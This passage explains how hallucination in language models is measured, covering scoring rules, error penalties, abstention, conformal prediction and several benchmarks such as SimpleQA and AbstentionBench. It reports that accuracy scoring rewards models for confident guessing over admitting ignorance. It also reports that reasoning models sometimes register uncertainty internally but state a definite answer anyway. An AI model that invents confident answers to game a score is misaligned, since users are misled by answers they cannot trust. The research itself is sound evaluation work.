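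An overall error rate depends heavily on how many questions of each kind the designer includes. In the gridworlds, GPT-5.5 made errors on 0.4% of questions about things in plain view, but on 25.3% of those about cause and effect, such as which squares a flood will have blocked by a later time. On questions that test whether the model recognises the limits of its evidence, its error rate was 0.1% in the gridworlds and 23.1% in the terminal.

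Liu and colleagues use a very broad definition of hallucination that includes every false answer. It covers cases where a model reads the chess board correctly but miscounts the undefended pieces after a hypothetical move, which most people would call a reasoning error. Several models that answered without reasoning first were wrong on about half of the questions about the current board. Random guessing would do roughly as well on yes-or-no questions, so many of the models' correct answers may have been lucky guesses.

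The terminal results need more caution than the others. GPT-5.4 wrote the questions, and Liu and colleagues kept only those it rated both hard and clearly answerable, so the rates don't show how often an agent errs in ordinary work. The models that reasoned could also use up to 16,000 tokens, while those that didn't could use only 256, which partly explains the gap between the two groups.

Where a model had a temperature setting, Liu and colleagues set it to zero, which is close to greedy decoding. They acknowledge that their questions measure a model's stated beliefs and that the model may hold a wider distribution internally. But a world that a program can rebuild at will is also well suited to measuring distributions. A researcher could ask each question 20 times at a normal temperature, and the program would grade every answer without extra human labour. In a world with random events,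 the program could also calculate the correct probabilities.

### Three rates from one set of answers

Evaluators who agree on which answers are false can still report different hallucination rates. Suppose a model answers 60 of 100 questions correctly and 30 wrongly, and abstains on 10. Its hallucination rate is 30% of all questions, 33% of the questions it attempted, or 75% of the questions it didn't answer correctly.

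The 30% estimates the error rate. The 33% indicates how much a user should distrust an answer the model has given. The 75% indicates how often the model invents an answer instead of abstaining when it lacks the right one.

At its launch in November 2025, AA-Omniscience, a benchmark of 6,000 factual questions from the company Artificial Analysis, defined its hallucination rate as the number of wrong answers divided by the number of responses that were not correct. This rate can be much higher than the error rate. A model that answers 99 questions correctly and one wrongly has an error rate of 1% but a hallucination rate of 100%, because it answered the one question on which it should have abstained. The benchmark's main index avoids this problem by subtracting the percentage of wrong answers from the percentage of correct ones, which gives this model a score of 98.

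When the hallucination rate is wrong answers divided by attempts, a model that answers one question incorrectly and abstains on the other 99 has a rate of 100%. Dividing by all questions lowers that model's rate to 1%, but it also gives a model that abstains on every question a rate of 0%, the best possible score.

Kalai and colleagues published the full counts for two OpenAI models on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions, such as which years the Mexican politician Santa Anna was vice president. The last two rows follow from their figures.

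| | GPT-5-mini | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 16.0% | 20.6% |
| Wrong | 20.8% | 76.8% |
| Abstained | 63.2% | 2.6% |
| Wrong, as a share of attempts | 57% | 79% |
| Wrong, as a share of responses that were not correct | 25% | 97% |

GPT-5-mini hallucinates less by all of these measures, although the size of the gap depends on the denominator. In other cases the ranking changes. A model with 20 correct answers, 35 wrong ones and 45 abstentions has a higher hallucination rate than the 60-30-10 model as a share of all questions (35% against 30%) and of attempts (64% against 33%), but a much lower one as a share of responses that were not correct (44% against 75%). If a benchmark publishes all three counts, readers can calculate whichever rate they need.

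### Why accuracy always favours guessing

Accuracy gives one point for a correct answer and none for a wrong answer or an abstention. By this measure, o4-mini scores higher than GPT-5-mini on SimpleQA, although it gives more than three times as many wrong answers.

Kalai and colleagues prove that under such scoring abstaining is never the best response, whatever the test-taker believes. They assume that there are finitely many plausible answers and that at least one is correct. The test-taker's probabilities that each answer is correct must then add up to at least 1, so at least one answer has a probability above zero. Giving that answer has a positive expected score, while abstaining scores zero. A blind guess at a birthday has an expected score of only 1/365 of a point, but a model that developers select for accuracy still does better by guessing.

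Scoring by accuracy also favors a model that always gives its most probable answer, like the "red" strategy for the box of cards. Training for accuracy may therefore concentrate the model's distribution on that answer as well as discourage abstention. Repeated samples would then agree more often than the evidence warrants, so any method that relies on disagreement between samples would rate the model as more certain.

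To find out how common this scoring is, Kalai and colleagues reviewed ten influential benchmarks. Eight came from HELM Capabilities and the Open LLM Leaderboard, which combine existing tests: MMLU-Pro, GPQA, Omni-MATH, IFEval, WildBench, BIG-Bench Hard, the hardest problems in MATH, and MuSR. The other two were SWE-bench, which tests programming, and Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 expert-level questions. Nine of the ten give essentially no credit for "I don't know". On SWE-bench, for example, a model gets the same score for answering that it can't fix a bug as for submitting a broken fix.

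WildBench, the exception, has a language model grade replies to real users on a ten-point scale. Under its instructions, replies that don't meaningfully help the user get 3 or 4 points, and fair replies with problems such as factual errors or hallucinations get 5 or 6. An honest "I don't know" could therefore score lower than a reply that looks helpful but contains an invented fact.

Humanity's Last Exam also reports calibration error, but Kalai and colleagues argue that this doesn't measure hallucination. A model that guesses people's birthdays with suitably low confidence can be well calibrated and still be wrong nearly every time. A model that answers every question correctly but states 0% confidence never hallucinates, yet it has the worst possible calibration error.

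The review describes the two combined leaderboards as they stood around June 2025, and the Open LLM Leaderboard stopped updating that year. The review also covers only the most prominent tests. HELM's safety leaderboard includes a test of social bias in which "I don't know" is often the correct answer. One question describes a Christian and a Muslim fleeing the scene of a bombing and asks which of them probably planted the bomb.

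### Error penalties and confidence thresholds

The traditional remedy is to subtract points for wrong answers. Let a correct answer score 1, an abstention 0 and a wrong answer −L, where L is the penalty. If a model's answer is correct with probability q, its expected score is

q × 1 − (1 − q) × L

Answering is better than abstaining when this is above zero. Rearranging gives q(1 + L) > L, so the model should answer only if

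q > t, where t = L/(1 + L)

Here t is the confidence threshold. With no penalty, t is zero and any guess is worth making. A penalty of 1 gives a threshold of 50%, a penalty of 3 gives 75% and a penalty of 9 gives 90%. In the other direction, L = t/(1 − t), so a threshold of 75% requires a penalty of 0.75/0.25 = 3. (The 2025 preprint misprints this penalty as 2.)

The penalty needed to discourage blind guessing depends on the number of possible answers. A blind guess at a birthday has a 1/365 chance of being right, so any penalty above 1/364 of a point is enough. The penalty has to exceed 1/3 of a point for four-option questions and 1 point for yes-or-no questions.

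A designer can create the same incentive by rewarding abstention. If a correct answer scores 1, an abstention t and a wrong answer 0, a model again does better by answering only when q exceeds t. The formula (s − t)/(1 − t) converts this score s into the penalty version. At t = 0.75, the model with 60 correct answers, 30 wrong ones and 10 abstentions averages 0.60 + 0.10 × 0.75 = 0.675. This converts to (0.675 − 0.75)/0.25 = −0.3, the same as 0.60 − 0.30 × 3. The model therefore scored worse than if it had always abstained, which would have given it zero on the penalty version.

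A grader can apply the penalty for wrong answers using only an answer key, but the best strategy depends on how probable the model's chosen answer is. Over a long enough test, penalties therefore make the score on a fact check depend on the distribution that produced the answers, although a lucky guess still earns full marks on any single question.

The model also needs discrimination, the ability to distinguish questions it will probably get right from those it will probably get wrong. A model that is right 70% of the time and assigns 70% confidence to every answer is perfectly calibrated but has no discrimination, so it will answer every question at a confidence threshold of 50% and none at 75%. Princeton University's *HAL Reliability Evaluation*, which tests AI agents on repeated runs of the same tasks, reports that calibration has improved noticeably in recent leading models. Discrimination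 has not shown the same improvement, and its trends differ between benchmarks.

### Stating the scoring rule in the question

No single penalty for wrong answers suits every use. Kalai and colleagues point out that inventing what an abbreviation stands for does less harm than inventing how many people a lift can carry. If a test doesn't state its penalty, a model has no way to determine how cautious the test's designer intended it to be, and it will lose points if it strikes a different balance. Kalai and colleagues propose an open rubric, in which each question includes the scoring rule. A designer can add such a rule to an existing benchmark without writing new questions.

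When GPT-5-mini and o4-mini were told in the question that abstaining would earn nothing, GPT-5-mini's abstentions on SimpleQA fell from 63.2% to 1.5% and its accuracy rose from 16.0% to 21.8%. The accuracy of o4-mini hardly changed, at 20.2%, so GPT-5-mini now scored higher. GPT-5-mini had looked less knowledgeable because it was abstaining on questions that it could have answered correctly.

In their main experiment, Kalai and colleagues asked whether the choice of scoring would encourage a developer to adopt a method that reduces hallucination. The method is similar to semantic entropy but cruder. The model answers a question twice and then judges whether its two answers are consistent. If they are, it returns the first one, and otherwise it abstains. They ran this in February 2026 on all 4,326 SimpleQA questions with four models, first with a closed rubric (the plain question) and then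 with an open one. Each cell below gives the average score without the method, then with it.

| | Closed rubric, L = 0 | Closed rubric, L = 1 | Open rubric, L = 0 | Open rubric, L = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 → 0.61 | 0.43 → 0.52 | 0.71 → 0.73 | 0.46 → 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49 → 0.42 | 0.05 → 0.28 | 0.50 → 0.51 | 0.18 → 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 → 0.36 | 0.02 → 0.21 | 0.49 → 0.51 | 0.22 → 0.26 |
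| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 → 0.34 | 0.07 → 0.14 | 0.46 → 0.47 | 0.14 → 0.17 |

The method lowers every model's score in the first column, which is ordinary accuracy, and raises every score in the other columns. All the differences are statistically significant. A developer who looks only at accuracy would reject the method, even though it prevents many false answers.

In the closed-rubric columns, the score at L = 1 is the share of correct answers minus the share of wrong ones, so GPT-5 gave wrong answers to 49 − 5 = 44% of the questions without the method and 42 − 28 = 14% with it. The method reduced correct answers by 7 percentage points and wrong answers by 30. This improves the score if the penalty for a wrong answer is more than 7/30, or about 0.23, of the credit for a correct one. For the other three models, the break-even penalty is between about 0.3 and 0.5. The method is therefore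 worthwhile even if a wrong answer does only half as much harm as a correct answer does good. GPT-5's remaining wrong answers are errors it made consistently enough to pass its own check.

The small gains in the third column have a different source. When the question included an instruction never to abstain, Kalai and colleagues had the model pick the better of its two answers instead. The gains show that a second attempt helps a little, not that abstaining can raise accuracy.

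They also tried open rubrics with penalties of 3 and 9. The method helped again, but without it all four models had negative average scores, so each would have done better by abstaining on every question. A negative score at L = 3 means fewer than 75% of a model's attempted answers were correct, although it had been told to answer only if it was more than 75% likely to be right. The models abstained more as the threshold rose, but not nearly enough.

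Asking the same question at several thresholds also gives a rough estimate of the model's confidence. A model that answers at 50% and abstains at 75% behaves as if its chance of being right is between the two. This method takes far fewer outputs than estimating a distribution by repeated sampling. However, it depends on how well the model estimates its chance of being right, and the negative scores suggest that these models estimated it poorly.

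Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that closed rubrics are closer to ordinary use, because people rarely state a confidence threshold when they ask a question. A model could do well on open rubrics by following the stated rule and still give confident guesses when a user leaves the rule out. A closed test with penalties chosen for each question could check whether a model is more cautious about a lift's capacity than about an abbreviation without being told to be, but someone would have to assign a number to the harm from each wrong answer. The scoring also doesn't cover hedged replies such as "I would guess 3 July", which are neither full answers nor abstentions.

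The experiment shows that scoring by accuracy can penalise a method that most users would want. It used one benchmark, default settings and a single simple method, so its results are not a ranking of the four models. It also doesn't show that developers would build more honest models if leaderboards changed, because that depends on how much weight they give leaderboards.

### Repeating each question

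All these tests can be run with one answer per question, but their scores then give little information about how a model's answers to any single question vary. Google researchers Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues addressed this in *Humanity's First Exam*, a benchmark published in November 2026, by collecting six answers to each task from 18 models. The benchmark has 544 tasks that most people find easy, such as counting the coffee mugs in a picture that have no steam rising from them. The tasks come in 136 families of four, each with an original and three close variants.

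They report three main figures for a task. The first, pass@1, is the share of answers that are correct. The figure called pass@4 is the probability that at least one of four answers is correct, and pass^4 is the probability that all four are. If c of the six answers are correct, then

pass@4 = 1 − C(6 − c, 4)/C(6, 4) and pass^4 = C(c, 4)/C(6, 4)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a.

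| Correct answers out of six | pass@1 | pass@4 | pass^4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 5 | 83% | 100% | 33% |
| 3 | 50% | 100% | 0% |
| 0 | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The benchmark's main score multiplies the pass^4 figures of the four tasks in a family. A single wrong answer out of 24 therefore reduces the family's score from 100% to 33%, and small differences in accuracy produce large differences in score. GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 differed by 6.6 points in accuracy (97.8% and 91.2%) but by 29.4 points in family score (92.4% and 63.0%).

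Repeating each task can distinguish models that have the same accuracy. Suppose one model always fails one task in six and always passes the rest, while another gets five out of six answers right on every task. Both have an accuracy of 83%, but the first has an average pass^4 of 83% and the second 33%. Kelly and colleagues found that, on average, about half of the shortfall in family scores came from tasks where all six answers were wrong, and half from tasks where some were right and some wrong. A method that looks for disagreement between right and wrong answers would detect only the second half.

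For each task, the benchmark estimates one property of the conditional distribution, the total probability of correct answers. Six samples give only a rough estimate, and the score doesn't reflect how the rest of the probability is spread. In their 2025 preprint, Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 ten times how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK". It answered 2 or 3 every time, although there is only one. Counting correct answers gives zero out of ten, the same score as if the model had answered 2 each time. A measure of spread such as semantic entropy would be higher for the mix of 2s and 3s.

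A score like pass^4 also rewards models whose answers don't show their uncertainty. Suppose a model assigns 60% probability to its best answer on each question, and those answers are correct 60% of the time. If it always gives its best answer, all four attempts will be correct on 60% of questions. If it samples answers in proportion to their probabilities, all four will be correct only 0.6⁴, or 13%, of the time. Declining to answer scores zero, so pass^4 still rewards guessing, and it also rewards repeating the same guess. This is reasonable for tasks as easy as counting mugs, where a correct answer is always available, but it would be a poor way to score questions about obscure birthdays.

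Kelly and colleagues describe their subject as reliability, not hallucination, and the errors are consistent with that description. A language model that classified the wrong answers attributed about 73% of them to misperceiving an image, such as miscounting objects. In about 8%, the tested model had answered a familiar version of the question or accepted a false premise, which is closer to what people usually mean by hallucination. The failures also included the 1.6% of Claude Opus 5.5's responses that its provider blocked on safety grounds. Counting these lowered the model's family score from 67.4% to 63.0%.

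The error rates are also a poor guide to everyday use, because the designers kept a task only if at least one model on a test panel had failed it. The comparison with people is more informative. Individual people were right 90.8% of the time on the original task in each family, so the best models were more accurate overall than a single person, even on tasks selected for being hard for models.

Princeton's evaluation of agents found a similar gap between solving a task at least once and solving it every time. It also comes closer to comparing whole distributions, because it examines how an agent's actions vary between runs. Agents tended to choose a similar mix of actions each time but perform them in a different order. The distribution here is over actions rather than answers, and a varied order may be harmless if several orders work equally well.

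### Asking the same questions every day

In *A benchmark for AI to build trust*, the British fact-checking charity Full Fact explains that it puts the same set of questions to leading models every day and scores the answers on factuality, transparency, timeliness, consistency and civic responsibility. A model is consistent if it gives materially the same answer over time and when a question is worded differently.

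The first report, Full Fact's *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, covers ten weeks of daily chatbot answers. Staff annotated repeated responses to 22 questions, ranging from simple facts to disputed matters such as voter ID and support for asylum seekers. Many answers were accurate, and no model repeated the central misinformation associated with the more sensitive questions. But chatbots sometimes presented outdated figures as current, or described a rule from one part of the UK as if it applied everywhere. In a handful of cases, their answers were also clearly inconsistent.

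Ten weeks of daily answers make about 70 per question, many more than the six in Humanity's First Exam. If they all came from one unchanged distribution, a 30% error rate estimated from them would have a standard error of about 5 percentage points. But during those weeks a company may update its chatbot, and the web pages the chatbot consults and the facts themselves may change. A wrong answer on Sunday followed by a right one on Monday could reflect any of these changes or none of them, since a model that answers a question correctly with a constant probability of 50% will produce that sequence a quarter of the time.

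Consistency can even conflict with accuracy. If the government changes a benefit rule in the fifth week, a chatbot should change its answer, and one that repeats the old rule is consistent but wrong. Full Fact scores timeliness separately, which helps annotators tell the two cases apart. The benchmark therefore measures whether a person who asks on a given day will get a sound answer, which matters to the public. To measure a conditional distribution as well, Full Fact would have to ask each question several times on the same day. Differences within a day would mostly reflect sampling, and larger differences between days would suggest a change in the model or its sources.

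## What each definition implies for abstention

A model can avoid stating a falsehood by declining to answer. Under some definitions this prevents a hallucination, but under others the refusal is itself a hallucination.

### Reporting how many questions a model answers

Under an output-level definition, "I don't know" contains no false claim about the subject of the question. A model that gives this reply to every question therefore never hallucinates. Kalai and colleagues call such a model degenerate, since it avoids errors but fails at the basic task of modelling language. A low hallucination rate means little unless the evaluator also reports coverage, the share of questions that the model answers.

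Suppose one model answers all 100 questions on a test and gets 20 wrong, while another answers only ten of them and gets two wrong. In both cases 20% of the answers are false, but the first model gives 80 correct answers and the second gives eight. Reporting coverage, the share of questions a model answers, shows this difference, since it is 100% for the first model and 10% for the second.

A model's coverage (the share of questions it answers) and its error rate should come from the same run. In a table that Kalai and colleagues published in 2025, the mini version of GPT-5 abstained on 52% of the SimpleQA questions and got 26% wrong. In their 2026 run, it abstained on 63% and got 21% wrong. Combining the 2026 error rate with the 2025 coverage would describe a result that neither run produced.

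Even together, the two figures don't show whether a model abstains on the questions it would probably get wrong. If a model is right 60% of the time and abstains on a random half of the questions, about 40% of its remaining answers will be wrong. To check whether its abstentions are better than random, a tester has to learn how the model would have answered the questions it skipped.

### When "I don't know" counts as a hallucination

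"I don't know" is a hallucination under Jesson and colleagues' definition if the mechanism produces only dates, or only the four news labels. One of Llama-2-7B's six wrong labels for the story about canoeists was "Other", which was perhaps the closest it came to abstaining but still counted as an error.

A user can allow abstention by including it in the worked examples. If the mechanism gives either "I don't know" or a single correct date, then at ε = 0.05 "I don't know" belongs to the likely set when the mechanism gives it 10% of the time, but not when it gives it only 2% of the time. Whether the reply is acceptable therefore depends on how common it is in the task, not on whether the model can answer correctly.

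Kalai and colleagues instead define abstention as valid, even for a question on which the training distribution never abstains. This fits a ranking they quote from OpenAI's rules for its models, which puts a correct answer above no answer and no answer above a wrong one. The ranking is a value judgement. It is sensible for facts that a model may not have learned, but less sensible for a request like "Name any date in autumn", where a model that answers "I don't know" has failed an easy task.

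### Using probabilities to decide when to answer

The probabilities behind a distribution-level definition are still useful for deciding when to abstain. In the earlier task with three possible answers, the posterior gives a probability of 0.8 to the mechanism under which a is correct. If a correct answer scores 1 and an abstention 0, the expected score for answering a is

- 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2 when an error costs 3 points, so the model should answer
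- 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 × 9 = −1.0 when an error costs 9 points, so it should abstain.

The evidence is the same in both cases, and only the cost of an error has changed.

The decision also depends on how the program chooses its answer. If it samples one instead of always returning a, the answer is wrong with probability 0.334, the posterior hallucination rate (PHR) worked out earlier. At a penalty of 3, the expected score from sampling is 0.666 − 0.334 × 3, or about −0.34, which is worse than abstaining, even though answering a is better than abstaining. A rule for abstention should therefore use the probability that the particular answer is wrong rather than the PHR, which averages over all the answers the model might give.

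*Mitigating LLM Hallucinations via Conformal Abstention* (Abbasi-Yadkori, Kuzborskij and colleagues, 2024) points out that entropy has the same drawback. If a model gives its best answer a probability of 0.8 and one other answer 0.2, the entropy is 0.50 nats. If 20 other answers share the 0.2 equally, the entropy rises to 1.10 nats, although the best answer is just as likely to be correct. With a cut-off of 1 nat, the model would answer in the first case and abstain in the second.

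A model may also be able to give a less precise but still useful answer instead of abstaining. Kalai and colleagues propose a standard called behavioural calibration, under which a model gives the most useful response for which its confidence is at least a threshold t. If it has learned only that Adam Kalai's birthday is in autumn, any exact date has a 1/91 chance of being right, but "sometime in autumn" meets even a 90% threshold. A tester can check this behaviour by comparing accuracy and errors at different thresholds, without asking the model to state a probability.

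### Is hallucination inevitable?

In their 2025 preprint, Kalai and colleagues argue that hallucinations are inevitable only for base models, which have gone through pretraining but no later training. They describe a system with a calculator and a database of questions and answers. It answers questions in the database, such as the chemical symbol for gold, and calculations such as 3 + 8, and it replies "I don't know" to everything else. It never hallucinates if its database is correct and abstention counts as valid. The example disproves the claim that every system must hallucinate, but it gives little evidence about whether a system that answers a wide range of questions can avoid hallucinating.

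"Only for base models" is also broader than the theorem behind it. According to the preprint, a base model that only repeats error-free training texts makes no errors. The proof shows only that a model must make some errors if it is calibrated to its training distribution and lacks some of the facts.

Abstaining avoids the errors by breaking this calibration. Suppose 20% of questions are about people whose birthdays never appeared in the training data, and the training distribution answers such questions with a date 90% of the time. A model that matches this distribution will guess a date on 18% of all questions, and nearly all of those guesses will be wrong. If the model instead abstains on all questions about these people and matches the training distribution on the rest, it makes no errors, but it gives "I don't know" 18 percentage points more probability than the training distribution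 does. The miscalibration term, δ, is then 0.18, which cancels the singleton rate, also about 0.18, so the lower bound on errors falls to zero.

The 2026 paper therefore concludes that aligned models "should not hallucinate and hence should be poorly calibrated". This refers to calibration to the training distribution. A model that abstains can still have well-calibrated confidence. It can state the birthdays it has learned with nearly 100% confidence and be right nearly every time. If required to guess an unknown birthday, it can report a confidence of 1/365, which is also accurate.

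Other researchers use "inevitable" in a different sense. Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli (2024) proved that any language model will hallucinate on infinitely many inputs, whatever its design or training data. Suzuki, He and colleagues (2025) strengthen this result in *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible*. They treat a model as a computable function h that maps each input s to one output, and they give each input a nonempty set of acceptable outputs, F₀(s). The model hallucinates on s if h(s) is not in F₀(s). They prove that for some choice of F₀, every model hallucinates on infinitely many inputs.

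The proof uses a diagonal argument, roughly as follows. Suppose we list all computable models as h₁, h₂, and so on, and all inputs as s₁, s₂, and so on. For each input sₙ, we accept only an output that none of the first n models produces. Every model then fails on the input with its own number and on all later inputs, so h₅ fails on s₅, s₆, and so on.

The list also includes a program that always prints "I don't know", so that reply must be wrong under the proof's F₀ for infinitely many inputs. If abstention is valid for every question, as Kalai and colleagues stipulate, no such F₀ is possible and the theorem doesn't apply. The two claims can both be correct because they use different definitions of an acceptable reply.

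Suzuki and colleagues also argue that failing on infinitely many inputs may not matter in practice. Suppose users send the first input on a list with probability 1/2, the second with probability 1/4, the third with probability 1/8, and so on. A model that fails on every input after the twentieth fails on infinitely many inputs, but users see a failure about once in a million questions. Assuming some prior knowledge of how long the inputs are, they prove that a suitable algorithm and training data of sufficient quantity and quality can bring the probability of hallucination as close to zero as desired. They conclude that practical failures come from the data or the algorithm, not from the limit shown by the diagonal argument.

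That conclusion is fair, but "enough" data may be impossible to collect. The theorem assumes no structure in language or facts, so in the worst case the training data must cover nearly every question that users ask. For example, a model can't infer Kalai's birthday from other people's birthdays, however many it sees. The singleton rate estimates how far a finite training set falls short of complete coverage. Suzuki and colleagues set aside Kalai and Vempala's lower bound on the grounds that it applies when the training data and the real world have different distributions, but the bound also holds when the distributions are the same. With finite data, a model still needs a way to handle questions it can't answer.

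### An abstention rule with a guarantee

To apply a threshold, a designer has to know how a model's confidence relates to its errors. Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues use conformal prediction, a statistical technique that sets the threshold from a small set of questions with known answers. In their experiments, they generated one greedy answer and ten sampled answers with Gemini Pro, a Google model from 2023. They then used the same model to judge how many of the ten matched the greedy answer. The system abstained if this count fell below the threshold λ and otherwise gave the greedy answer.

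Let Lₙ(λ) be the share of the n calibration questions that the system would answer wrongly at threshold λ, and let α be the highest error rate that the designer will accept. The method picks the smallest λ for which

n/(n + 1) × Lₙ(λ) + 1/(n + 1) ≤ α

With 99 calibration questions and α = 0.1, the system may answer at most nine of them wrongly. With ten questions and α = 0.05, even zero wrong answers give 1/11, which is above 0.05, so the system abstains on every question.

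The expected share of new questions that the system answers wrongly is then at most α, whatever the language model. This guarantee has several limits:

- The new questions must be exchangeable with the calibration questions, which holds if both are random draws from the same source. A system calibrated on trivia has no guarantee on medical questions.
- The bound is an average over possible calibration sets, so one unlucky set can produce a threshold that is too low. The paper also tests stricter methods that hold with high probability for the set actually used.
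- The bound applies to wrong answers as a share of all questions. A system that abstains on 80 of 100 questions and gets half of the other 20 wrong meets a 10% limit, although half of its answers are false.

Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues compared the match count with the log-probability of the greedy answer. They used TriviaQA, whose answers are short, and Temporal Sequences, whose puzzles about when someone could have visited a place often produced long answers. These are the results with the largest calibration sets, of 800 and 3,200 questions.

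| | Match count: abstained | Match count: wrong | Log-probability: abstained | Log-probability: wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Temporal Sequences, α = 0.1 | 11.2% | 6.5% | 21.9% | 8.4% |
| Temporal Sequences, α = 0.05 | 40.5% | 1.5% | 61.4% | 3.8% |
| TriviaQA, α = 0.1 | 100% | 0% | 54.4% | 6.2% |

On the puzzles, the system answered more questions with fewer errors when it used the match count. However, halving the permitted error rate raised abstention from 11% to 41%.

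On TriviaQA, the system using the match count met the 10% error limit (α = 0.1) only by abstaining on every question. Ten is the highest possible count, so even answers that matched all ten samples must have included too many errors. Either the model repeated the same falsehoods, or it judged different answers to be the same. At α = 0.2, the system abstained on only 14% of the questions and answered about 13% wrongly. With a finer version of the score, which uses the model's probabilities for each possible count, the system abstained on 65% at α = 0.1.

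The guarantee also covers only the errors the grader detects. For the puzzles, a language model graded each answer against the answer key, and Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues estimate that the true error rate could be up to five percentage points higher than the measured one. With a measured rate of 6.5%, the true rate could therefore exceed the 10% limit.

### Questions that have no answer as asked

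Sometimes a model should abstain because the question has no definite answer, however much the model knows. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 models on 20 datasets that mix more than 35,000 such questions with answerable ones. One asks how much prednisone to give a dog at 5 mg per kilogram but omits the dog's weight. Others contain false premises, ask for personal opinions, concern events after the model's training or have answers that nobody knows. Kirichenko and colleagues created unanswerable mathematics and science problems by deleting the information before the final question in existing problems.

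Their main measure is recall, the share of unanswerable questions on which a model abstains. They define abstention broadly, so it includes saying "I don't know", asking for missing information such as a dog's weight, and warning about a false premise. A small language model judged the replies and agreed with human labels 88% of the time.

Abstention recall ranged from nearly perfect on one set of unknowable questions to nearly zero on MediQ, a medical dataset. Larger Llama models were hardly any better at abstaining than smaller ones. Two models with extra training in reasoning had recall 24% lower on average than the models they were built from, even in mathematics and science. When s1.1, one of the two, was given longer to reason, it solved more answerable problems, but its abstention stayed the same or got worse.

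These models often invented the missing information, and their reasoning sometimes expressed uncertainty that the final answer left out. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) similarly found that reasoning models can internally distinguish solvable from unsolvable problems but fail to abstain. When Kirichenko and colleagues gave their judge the reasoning as well as the final answer, precision fell, meaning the judge counted more abstentions on questions the model should have answered.

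All the models in AbstentionBench date from 2024 or early 2025, so the scores don't describe current systems. The comparison between models with and without reasoning training is more informative, although it covers only two pairs. Changing the reasoning effort of OpenAI's o1 gave mixed results.

### Training and prompting models to abstain

Kirichenko and colleagues tested successive versions of Tülu 3, an open model based on Llama 3.1, to see how each stage of training affected abstention. Training on example responses and then on preferences between responses improved abstention on most kinds of question, but not on those with missing context. The final stage, reinforcement learning with rewards for verifiably correct answers, reduced abstention. The researchers suspect that a clear-cut reward for correctness teaches a model to give definite answers to everything.

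A reward for abstaining would change this incentive, as it does in a benchmark, but it could also limit learning. Suppose a correct answer earns 1 and abstaining earns 0.3. A model that solves 20% of problems of a certain type might reach 60% with more training, but the reward would train it to abstain instead of attempting them.

Researchers have proposed several training methods of this kind, including rewards for abstaining and a special token that means "I don't know". Zong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *I-CALM*, instead try to improve abstention in existing models by changing only the prompt. They ask the model to state its confidence, tell it the payoffs (+1 for a correct answer, −1 for a wrong one and +0.4 for abstaining), and give it five principles, such as "Do not make assumptions without evidence." With these payoffs, answering is worthwhile only if the chance of being right is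 above 70%.

After each abstention, Zong and colleagues ask the model for its best guess, which shows whether it withheld a wrong answer or a correct one. They ran the main test on PopQA, a set of factual questions, many about obscure subjects. The table converts their results into rounded counts of correct answers, wrong answers and abstentions per 100 questions.

| | Plain question | Told to say "I don't know" if uncertain | I-CALM |
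|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 45 correct, 52 wrong, 3 abstained | 23 correct, 6 wrong, 71 abstained | 36 correct, 20 wrong, 44 abstained |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 56 correct, 44 wrong, 0 abstained | 48 correct, 23 wrong, 30 abstained | 48 correct, 23 wrong, 29 abstained |
| Llama 3 8B | 31 correct, 66 wrong, 4 abstained | 0 correct, 0 wrong, 100 abstained | 22 correct, 23 wrong, 55 abstained |

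The plain instruction to admit uncertainty had very different effects on the three models. Llama almost stopped answering, with coverage of 0.2%, which again shows why a low error rate should be reported with coverage. I-CALM kept all three models usable. On Gemini, its totals were almost the same as with the plain instruction, but its abstentions were better targeted. With I-CALM, Gemini withheld 50% of the answers that would have been wrong and 12% of those that would have been right, compared with 47% and 16% under the plain instruction.

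Zong and colleagues also compared I-CALM with a simpler method, which ranks answers by the model's stated confidence and keeps as many as I-CALM does. They measure how well abstentions target errors with a score, J, which is the share of wrong answers held back minus the share of correct answers held back. Random abstention scores 0 and perfect targeting scores 1. They report that I-CALM improved J by 28.7% on average, but most of that comes from Llama, where J rose by 78%. On GPT-5 mini, it fell by 8%. A wider set of tests gives better support for the full prompt, which had a higher J than partial versions in 14 of 15 combinations of model and dataset.

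The models don't seem to use the stated payoffs to calculate when to abstain. In one test on GPT-5 mini, Zong and colleagues raised the penalty for a wrong answer from 1 to 100, which should have made the model answer only when its confidence exceeded 99%. The share of its answers that were wrong hardly changed, at 42.5% compared with 41.8%. They then returned the penalty to 1 and raised the reward for abstaining to 40, so that abstaining scored higher than even a correct answer. The model still gave about two thirds of its correct answers instead of abstaining. Stated payoffs can make a model more cautious, but a designer can't assume that a stated confidence threshold of 90% will produce 90% accuracy.

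### Confident falsehoods and ambiguous questions

No threshold helps if the model's confidence is badly wrong. Suppose a model gives the misprinted birthday "12 May" a probability of 0.99. At a penalty of 9, answering has an expected score of 0.99 − 0.01 × 9 = 0.90, so the model answers and loses nine points. Raising the threshold would remove many correct answers before it removed this error. Conformal abstention has the same limitation, as Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues acknowledge. The model needs better data or a reliable source to consult. Even with a search tool, it still needs to be able to abstain. Kalai and colleagues point out that scoring by accuracy still rewards guessing whenever a search doesn't produce a confident answer.

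Ambiguous questions cause the opposite problem, because a model may abstain although it has the information it needs. Asked for the population of Georgia, a model might give the country's figure and the US state's figure a probability of 0.5 each, so neither passes a 75% threshold. "I don't know" would be misleading, and the model could instead output both populations or a clarifying question. Kalai and colleagues give the example of a question about phones in which the user means landlines but the response is about mobile phones. Their definition of an error can't handle this case because it depends only on the prompt and the response, not on what the user meant.

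AbstentionBench gives a request for clarification the same credit as "I don't know". This is reasonable for testing whether a model detects that information is missing, but "How much does she weigh?" helps the dog's owner much more. A benchmark of helpfulness would have to score the two replies separately.

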